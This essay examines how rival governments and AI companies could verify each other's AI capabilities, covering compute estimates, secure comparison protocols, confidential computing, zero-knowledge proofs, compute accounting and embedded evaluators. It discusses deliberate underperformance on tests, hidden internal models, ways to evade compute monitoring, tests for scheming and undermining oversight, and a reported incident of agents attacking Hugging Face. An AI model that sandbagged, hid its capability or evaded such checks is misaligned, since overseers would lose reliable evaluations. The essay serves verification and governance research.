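A follower can save compute by learning from the leader. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies have trained their models on answers from American models, the Chinese companies have benefited from training runs that someone else paid for. Judging them by their own data centres would then make them look weaker than they are.

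More compute still helps. Scher and Thiergart note that when better methods are available to everyone, whoever has the most chips can build the best model. But South can't tell which of North's methods are available to everyone.

### From FLOP to months

South may also be unsure how advanced North's methods are. Suppose North could be using either the latest methods or methods that are a year old, and methods improve threefold each year. South's highest estimate of North's *effective compute* (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods) is then about 20 times its lowest, which combines a factor of 6.7 from compute with a factor of 3 from methods.

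To convert this into time, suppose that leading developers use five times as much compute each year. With methods also improving threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year. The range then represents

log 20 / log 15 ≈ 1.1 years,

or about 13 months of progress. If methods improve sixfold each year, the range widens to a factor of 40, but effective compute also grows faster, by a factor of 30 a year. The answer is again about 13 months.

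That is longer than most claimed gaps between American and Chinese models. If the real gap were six months, South could observe North's site carefully for a year and still not know which of them was ahead.

The 13-month range runs from the lowest possible estimate to the highest, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in utilisation, cluster share and methods are independent, combining them in the usual way on a logarithmic scale narrows the range to about 8 months, which is still too wide to confirm or rule out most of the published gaps.

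A few facts from inside North would help enormously.

| What South finds out | Remaining range, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | about 13 months |
| The run used the whole cluster | 7 to 8 months |
| North's methods are up to date | 7 to 8 months |
| Both | about 2 months |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that "up to date" means the same thing in both countries and that nothing surprising happened late in training. But it suggests one well-placed employee could be more useful to South than a much better satellite.

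### What people inside could reveal

Governments could encourage such an employee to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that rewards people who report financial crimes. In 2016, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three whistleblowers who had revealed it later shared rewards of $83 million. Rewards may work less well across borders, where a researcher who talks to a foreign government risks prison for espionage. A secret project can also stop its staff from contacting anyone outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, but the rival would have to let the interviewers in.

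Staff movements can be revealing even if nobody talks. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that two of eight proposals for AI agreements include monitoring where researchers work. If several experts in training large models left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, a rival would want to know where they had gone. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded that American physicists were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Such signs would be weaker evidence today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research private and people change jobs often.

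Leaks can provide details that no sensor could. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing equipment, its training methods and the quality of Huawei's chips. The analysis checks technical claims against company disclosures, research papers and supply-chain data. This is a sensible use of outside observations, which may be too vague to establish North's capability level but can show that a leak doesn't fit the number of chips North could have.

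Spies could even steal a model or its training records. South could then test the model directly and avoid most of the guesswork, though it couldn't show North the results without revealing the theft.

### Warning without ranking

Outsiders can still learn something by watching data centres, because the largest training runs still need huge amounts of equipment and power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government that sees a rival start building a site several times larger than any other will usually have a year or more to find out what it is for.

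Outsiders can also detect some large differences despite the uncertainty. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Suppose Huawei used its whole site for one training run with 50% utilisation, while the owner of Colossus 2 used only a quarter of its chips with 30% utilisation. The American run would still do about twice as much computing in the same time. An analyst could be fairly confident about that comparison, but not about which model would be better. Chinese developers could also increase their computing capacity by combining several sites or renting more chips abroad.

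Compute is therefore more useful for warning of a possible large training run than for ranking rivals, provided that officials remember how often such warnings will be false. A large new site might be for serving customers, which is what DeepSeek says its chips are for, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. It might also be for a national cloud service, as in Arnold's example of the United States raising a false alarm.

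The alarm also becomes less reliable over time for any particular capability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s today will take about 11,000 in two years. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. With newer chips, a run that needs roughly 100 MW today might need only 4 MW in two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. When the first country develops a dangerous capability, outsiders might see it building the data centre, but they might miss a second country that develops the same capability later.

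## Could rivals test each other's models without giving them away?

A government can get warning of a large training run by counting a rival's chips, but it needs a test to find out whose model is better. North won't hand over its best model for testing because South could copy its *weights* (the parameters set during training), and South won't hand over its secret questions because North could train on them. Ideally, each side would learn whether the other's model was within the agreed margin of its own, and nothing about weights, methods or questions.

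In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a simpler version of this problem, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. Cryptographers call the solutions *secure comparison*, and one of them can be explained fairly accurately using locked boxes.

Suppose North's model scored 73 on a test, South's scored 70, and the margin is five points. North sets out 101 locked boxes, numbered 0 to 100, with a slip of paper in each. The slips in boxes 68 to 78 read "within" and the others read "outside". South goes in alone, opens box 70, reads "within" and destroys the other boxes unopened. South now knows that North's model scored between 65 and 75, and North doesn't know which box South opened. Encryption can replace the boxes, letting South read only one slip without North seeing which.

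Computers can do this in well under a second, but they compare whatever numbers the two sides enter. The hard part is making sure that each number is the real score of a real model. North could fill the boxes as if it had scored 60. South could invent a score of 85 and open that box. If it could repeat this with other invented scores, it would soon find where "within" turns into "outside" and work out North's score exactly.

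### One way to run the test

Both sides would need a way to commit to a file without showing it, called a *cryptographic commitment*. They could make one with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. If North publishes a file's hash today and produces the file next month, anyone can hash the file again and see whether North has altered it.

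The protocol below is a simplified illustration that borrows from two proposals, one in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) and one in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. **Fix the rules.** North and South publish the skills they will test, the margin, the number of attempts and the computing time for each attempt. Otherwise, the side that did badly could claim afterwards that it had meant a different margin.
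2. **Freeze the models.** Each side publishes a hash of its model and harness. Neither can then swap in another model or train on the questions, which nobody has written yet.
3. **Write the questions.** Each side writes half of the tasks and publishes their hash, so that it can't change them after learning something about the rival's model.
4. **Check the building.** Engineers from both sides inspect the computers, the cables and the walls for altered chips and hidden transmitters.
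5. **Load the files.** Each side sends its files in encrypted form, and the computers compare their hashes with the published ones. Encryption prevents theft on the way, and the comparison catches a last-minute substitution.
6. **Run and mark the test.** Both models attempt every task, with no connection to the outside world. The marking program doesn't know which model wrote which answer.
7. **Release one word.** At a time fixed in advance, the system reports "within" or "outside". If it reported a score to 20 decimal places, North's test program could hide pieces of South's model in the digits. A program that could choose when to report could send a signal through the delay.
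8. **Wipe the computers.** Both sides watch the deletion, which prevents later theft. If they disagree about the result, they can bring back files with the same hashes and repeat the test.

Blind marking matters most when another AI model does the marking. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI judges changed some of their scores when the experimenters removed the blinding. The paper also proposes a similar system of commitments for checking the scores that companies publish.

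North can still write questions that suit the model it has just frozen. Suppose the two models would each score 65 on a fair test. North tailors its half, so its model scores 85 on North's questions and 65 on South's, while South's model scores 65 on both. North's average is 75, and the system wrongly reports that North is ahead by more than the margin. The computers could detect that North's model scored 20 points higher on North's questions than on South's, and report "the halves disagree" as a third possible answer. But the same pattern can arise honestly if North has built its model to be good at what North considers important.

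The test also has to be long. If two equally good models each solve about half of the tasks, luck alone will put their scores more than five points apart about 44% of the time in a test of 100 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, this happens about 2.4% of the time. (The models attempt the same tasks, which should cancel out some of the luck.)

Some skills can't be tested in a sealed building. Harack and colleagues warn that their approach can't, on its own, cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. The simulated company network that British and American testers used for Kimi K3 could presumably run inside the building, but a test of live web research couldn't.

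### Hardware that keeps secrets from its owner

Confidential computing could protect the models and questions while the test runs. A protected part of the processor encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, which uses it to sign an *attestation*, a statement that lists the hashes of the software and files it has loaded. South can check the signature and the hashes before it sends any questions.

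Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's servers. They loaded a model, a test program and a set of questions into the protected area, which produced a score and an attestation tying that score to all three. A customer who later uses a model on similar hardware can check whether it is the model that was tested.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. It had to be compressed to fit, and it ran on ordinary processors because Amazon's system didn't protect graphics chips.

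| How the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, ordinary processor, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed, ordinary processor, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed, graphics chip, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The protected test cost about 48 times as much as the unprotected one on a graphics chip and took about 110 times as long. Most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, since the protection itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

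CAISI allowed models up to a million tokens on some tasks. At 1.84 tokens a second, writing that many would take more than six days. On a graphics chip with a fivefold overhead, it would take about seven hours, so 100 such machines could get through 1,000 tasks in three days. A frontier model would need far more hardware, but this would probably cost little compared with training the model.

The table also shows that the uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher than the protected one, mainly because the protected model was compressed and could handle less text. That gap is larger than a five-point margin, so if North's model fits the protected hardware as it is and South's needs compressing, the security measures could decide the result.

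Confidential computing also requires trusting the hardware's maker, which in this case was Amazon. The two sides could repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers, and each could believe the result from the manufacturer it trusted. But every machine would hold the secret files, so a flaw in any machine could leak them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reported in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, while large models need many. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove that limit, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). But Nvidia didn't design the protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a government testing a rival's best model would have good reason to attempt one. Harack and colleagues cite a finding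 that a program can leak data from a protected chip by varying the chip's power use, if someone measures that power use 1,000 times a second.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince your friend, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

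North could use similar but far more complicated mathematics to prove that the model it committed to gave a particular answer to a question, without showing the weights. South wouldn't have to trust any chip. But the proofs take a lot of computing. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed about 13 minutes on a graphics chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3, from the same year, has 671 billion parameters.

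South could save time by checking a random sample. If North had faked 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. At 13 minutes each, the checks would take one chip nearly three days. That seems practical, at least for a small model, but a long task in which the model uses tools involves many more steps than a single answer.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns proofs of how a developer trained a model, and estimates the resources these proofs would require for 14 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The estimates combine measurements of separate operations, which is weaker evidence than a complete proof for a whole model would be. The developer commits to the weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a small program that proves someone calculated a benchmark score correctly, without showing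 the model's answers. As described, the program does not prove which model produced those answers.

Another drawback of these zero-knowledge proofs is that North has to see South's questions, because it runs its own model. South can keep the questions secret until North has committed to a model, but can't safely reuse them afterwards. Extending secure comparison to the model's whole calculation could in principle hide the questions too, but this is even slower. Confidential computing is much less demanding and lets both sides keep their questions secret, so it looks like the more practical choice for now, if they can agree on the hardware.

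### A building in a neutral country

To reduce the need to trust a manufacturer, Harack and colleagues propose controlling the building as well as the chips. Their *neutral mutually verified data centre* would probably be in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building, watch it continuously and approve whatever went in or out. Each might also keep the right to erase every computer there at once, in case the host country tried to seize them.

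North would keep its own data centres, and approved equipment in them would produce hashes of the work. North would then take selected files to the neutral building, where computers would check them against the hashes and run South's secret tests on them.

The equipment could be the confidential-computing features of existing chips, or new devices on the network cables that record a hash of everything that passes through. Harack and colleagues think simple network devices might take only several months to design, build and install. Engineers could make them with older, simpler technology than AI chips require, which would make them easier for both sides to inspect. But nobody yet knows how expensive or difficult they would be to use on a large scale.

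If the automatic tests gave an unclear result, human examiners could go in and look at only what North agreed to show them. They would send out one yes-or-no answer for each question, perhaps by raising a flag that people outside could see. Examiners can't forget North's secrets, so Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. They also mention isolating examiners for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

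They say that construction could start immediately and that a few years of serious effort might be enough to verify rules about data centres. That seems optimistic given the security problems they describe. They know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could resist a determined attack by a capable state, and no public solution to some of the problems that a neutral data centre would face. A neutral data centre would also be a more tempting target than any other, because it would hold both countries' best models.

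### An examiner attached to every chip

In Petrie and colleagues' design, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG), the examiner is a second processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read whatever goes in or out. Both are inside a sealed case. If anyone tries to open the case, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements.

This *guarantee processor* could run South's hidden test on North's model and reveal only the result, much as confidential computing does. It could also test a model at regular intervals during training, so South could learn of a sudden improvement before North finished the model. The processor's design would be public, and both governments could examine it.

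Public plans don't prove that a factory followed them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their results differ. Each side could also make the sealed cases for the other side's chips, which would give it a reason to make them as strong as possible.

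Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, and over a 99% chance if there were 5,000. If there were only one, the chance would be 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie say that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. Random inspection therefore protects the agreement against large-scale cheating much better than it protects either side's secrets.

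In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected FlexHEG to generally take two to five years, but they thought engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in less than two. Rivals would also have to deal with the millions of chips without the device.

### Is it North's best model?

Even if everything described so far works perfectly, South could still be falsely reassured. The protocol proves that a particular model got a particular result, but not that North submitted its best model or that the model performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, even for examiners with extensive access.

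Hashes help a little with the first problem. South could require the model in the test to have the same hash as the one North's customers use. Companies often modify a model between testing and release, so the parties might also need a record of the changes and a limit on their size. But none of this covers a better model that North uses only internally. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for such a model's effects on the economy or the armed forces, but they admit that its two most worrying uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

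South could use *compute accounting* to look for hidden models. North would declare every AI chip it had and what each had been used for. South would check the declarations, add up the computing, and see whether enough was unaccounted for to train an undeclared model. If the accounts were complete, they would include every model that came out of a large training run. South could then choose which ones to test, instead of accepting the one North preferred to show.

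Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small, randomly chosen parts of it. North would supply saved copies of the model from various points in training, with the data and settings for the next stretch. Inspectors would rerun each chosen stretch on computers in the neutral building and check whether they got the same weights. This works best when the same calculation always gives exactly the same result. Software for running finished models can often do this, but training is harder to repeat. A small mismatch could then come from cheating or from a harmless difference in rounding, so inspectors could mistake one for the other.

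The accounts would have to be almost complete. Suppose North has 100,000 chips and accounts for 95% of their time over a year. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working all year, enough for roughly 15 training runs the size of DeepSeek's final one for V3 (2,048 chips for about two months). To leave room for less than one such run, North would have to account for about 99.7% of its chips' time.

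A developer can declare its total computing accurately and still hide how it used some of it. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10²⁵ operations uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ with these repeats. A dishonest developer could claim to have done the repeats, skip them, and spend a third of the declared computing on something else.

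Inspectors might be able to prevent large training runs without understanding what every chip was doing. They could divide the chips into small groups, for example of 128, and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, since text takes up little space, but the groups couldn't exchange the huge quantities of data that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart thought this method could be ready in less than a year. It may work less well against reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at problems are also text, so a restricted group could produce them and send them to a training run elsewhere.

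This later training can also be small enough to miss, as it was with DeepSeek's R1. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could also get around the limits by building several permitted models and combining them into a more capable system outside the monitored chips. They expect this to work less well than training one large model.

North may also have trained its best model before the accounting began. For future models, Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts each finished model with keys from both sides, so that North couldn't use a model until South had checked it and released its key. That would make hiding a model much harder, but South could delay North's most valuable projects by claiming it needed to check a model again.

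Complete accounting would therefore come close to establishing whether South has seen North's best model, but inspectors would have to visit every significant data centre, including military ones, and North would have to keep detailed records of its most secret work. South still would not know whether the model had performed as well as it could. Petrie and colleagues think that training records might show whether a developer had trained a model to do badly on tests, but that it would be very difficult to check this without exposing the developer's methods.

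### Who would write the next test?

North and South could each write half of the first test, but they would soon need another, because once both models score 96%, the test can't show which is more capable. If the testing took place in a sealed building, nobody outside would know this had happened, so the system would also have to report whether the tasks had become too easy.

The parties could replace a third of the tasks each year and use the rest to keep old and new scores comparable, much as CAISI does with its older benchmarks. They could also retest older reference models that they had already tested together. If a reference model did much worse than before, the new tasks would probably be flawed.

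Secret tests are difficult to challenge. South might include tasks with wrong answers, or a test program designed to steal information about North's model. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run checks on the other's hidden tests inside the protected system, and call in human examiners if those checks found a problem. They also want researchers to develop the test programs openly, so that only the questions would have to be secret, and to offer rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

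Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could eventually act as the examiner. Both sides would help build it, and it could spend weeks trying to draw out a model's full capability, then report a single result. A low score from this examiner could be more convincing than one from any fixed list of questions. But the examiner would probably have to be a very capable model itself, and each side would worry that the other had hidden something in it.

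### What could rivals do now?

Much of the technology for comparing *released* models already exists. Two institutes could now agree on the rules, exchange hashes of their questions and test small open-weight models on confidential-computing hardware. They would learn how often the system failed, how often it raised false alarms and whether they could agree on the scoring, without risking any secrets.

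For larger or closed models, they could replace some of the technology with people. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who watch the developer's own staff run an evaluation. The inspectors could bring South's questions on an encrypted disk, check the model's hash and see the answers without holding the weights. North's staff might learn the questions, and the inspectors might learn something about North's methods, so each side would have to decide how much it was willing to reveal.

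Checking everything that a large data centre does is further off. Stock exchanges already use devices that copy and time-stamp the data passing through their networks. AI rivals could adapt these devices to record hashes of the data, then later ask to inspect a random sample of it. They would first have to test the system against skilled attackers and agree on what to do when a hash didn't match. A faulty cable could produce the same mismatch as an attempt to cheat, and the agreement would soon collapse if a government treated every fault as a violation.

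## How do rival companies judge each other's level?

AI companies already make decisions that depend on how far ahead they are, even though they have no secure way to compare models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In late November, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he called this substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. Amodei needed some estimate of his competitors' unreleased models to say how much of a lead he was giving up.

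### Promises that depend on a rival

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

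Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set out two situations in which the company would delay its work if necessary. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has dramatically sped up AI progress.

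- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions.

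Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It would need to be confident about every competitor at once. If it were 90% sure about each of five rivals, and the judgements were independent, it would be only 59% sure about all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

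A rival's secrecy can therefore release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Proof that the two companies are level can also release it, unless the second promise applies. The policy doesn't define a "significant lead" in months or name a test for measuring one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and its November delay suggests it means this.

Anthropic makes these judgements itself, though outside reviewers may criticise its reasoning. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve its regular risk reports. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway, it must include in the report what it knows about how its models compare with theirs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must then also approve the report.

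In April 2025, OpenAI added a different kind of clause, explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*: it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Decoder reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's, because anyone can see that a competitor has released a model and can test at least some of its safeguards.

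Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 also said that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes further than any of these policies. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

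| Policy | What must be true of rivals | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Very little |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's management | The release and some of the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | They have not adopted similar protocols | The clause names nobody | Published policies, but not how well companies follow them |
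| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to AGI | The Charter names nobody | Very little |

The Charter's trigger is especially hard to apply. OpenAI would have to forecast whether a competitor would succeed within two years and judge that competitor's values, and it would have a strong commercial reason to conclude that the trigger hadn't been met.

### What companies can see

A company can usually buy access to its competitor's best released model and test it on its own secret tasks, which governments could never do with each other's missiles. But the competitor can withdraw access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

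AI researchers can also leave one company for a rival, whereas a physicist at an American weapons laboratory couldn't take a job at a Soviet one. California doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop such moves. New employees mustn't reveal trade secrets, and what they know soon goes out of date, but they can probably tell whether their new employer is far behind their old one. Information spreads socially too, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists house parties in San Francisco among the ways ideas leave the leading laboratories.

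Some AI companies supply their competitors and can learn a great deal about them that way. SpaceXAI, for example, makes its own models and owns the Colossus 1 data centre that Anthropic uses, so it presumably knows how many chips Anthropic has there and how much power they draw.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave competitors another source of information. Tech Trenches reports that the company's prospectus, filed in October, disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. The writer is scornful of Anthropic's motives but believes that some delay did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence for competitors than a blog post.

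Companies may also share an evaluator. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and has investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Competitors can read METR's findings on Anthropic and OpenAI, except what each company has kept confidential.

### What companies can't see

These sources are much less useful for models that a company doesn't release. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause may well make the public safer, but it also deprives competitors of their best evidence, which comes from buying access to a model and testing it.

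Competitors would particularly like to know how much of a company's research its own AI is doing, since that could turn a small lead into a large one, but the published figures come from the companies themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic produced that figure using ratings from its own models. Another company could rely on AI just as much but report a lower figure because it defines "leads" more strictly.

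A company may find even its own research automation hard to measure. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a sign that its models have become highly capable, if AI is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A competitor would have to make the same judgement without any of the internal data.

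In November, OpenAI suggested a measure that is easier to compare: *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. It published how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same and proposed using it as a measure for pacing, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. If a model typically gives the next token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure is better.

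Companies couldn't directly compare their published perplexity figures, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose North's model reads a passage as 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8. It then gives the whole passage a probability of (1/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1/2³⁰⁰. South's model reads the same passage as 75 longer tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, so the whole passage again has a probability of 1/2³⁰⁰. The two models predict the passage equally well, but North's perplexity is 8 and South's is 16.

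Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would make perplexity comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The companies would also have to use the same text, and it would have to be text that neither had trained on. They would need to agree on much more for a test of programming or hacking. But perplexity mainly measures the first stage of training, and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much a model can improve afterwards, so two companies with equal perplexity could still have very different models.

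### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the usual developer APIs, but each company relaxed some external safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

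Anthropic looked for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve itself or undermine oversight in the model's behavior. OpenAI examined whether Claude prioritized instructions correctly, resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, invented facts or schemed. These tests concern what a model tends to do, and a model can behave badly in all these ways without being very capable.

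In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more mistakes. These results can help someone choose a reliable assistant, but they don't show which model knows more. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 25 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The first may be more trustworthy, but the test doesn't show whether it knew the answers to the 70 questions it declined.

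The models were also already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Still, the companies showed that competitors can give each other better access than ordinary customers get, without a neutral building or special hardware. They could use the same arrangement to test capability, at least for released models.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He calls these *embedded evaluators* the key step in making promises to pace AI development verifiable. By pacing, he means building AI at a balanced rate that leaves time for safety work, without halting training. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. Amodei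 does not list comparing the company with its competitors among their tasks.

Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

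By December, Anthropic had partly kept its promise. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

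Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If each of the accord's six signatories picked its own auditor and method, the reports might be impossible to compare.

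Critics doubt that evaluators can check even one company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it has close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed such ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Gyges wrote before the October announcement, and the publication rights answer part of the complaint about independence, although Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. METR has also questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, but it agreed that the risk was low.

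An evaluator working inside two companies could in principle run the same tests on both companies' best internal models in the same week and announce only whether the results were within an agreed margin. Neither company can do this alone. The evaluator wouldn't need to know either model's architecture. METR already compares models that several companies have let it test.

The present arrangement seems designed to prevent this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This separation is sensible, since no company would show its plans to people who might discuss them with a competitor. But a comparison would then need explicit permission from both companies,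 and neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's October announcement provides for one.

Embedded evaluators could more easily check a delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model or will see when training starts, so outsiders have only the company's word for the delay. METR's team could presumably look at the schedule and chip records. That would help competitors tell whether Anthropic was keeping its promise, but they still wouldn't know how far ahead it had been when it stopped.

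### Would comparing notes be legal?

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Antitrust law is an obvious difficulty. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, a court might see this as an agreement to withhold better products from their customers. Exchanging secret test results or release dates could also be risky, because competitors can use such information to avoid competing.

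Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could argue that their case differs, for instance because they would still compete on price and service, but their lawyers might not want to test the argument.

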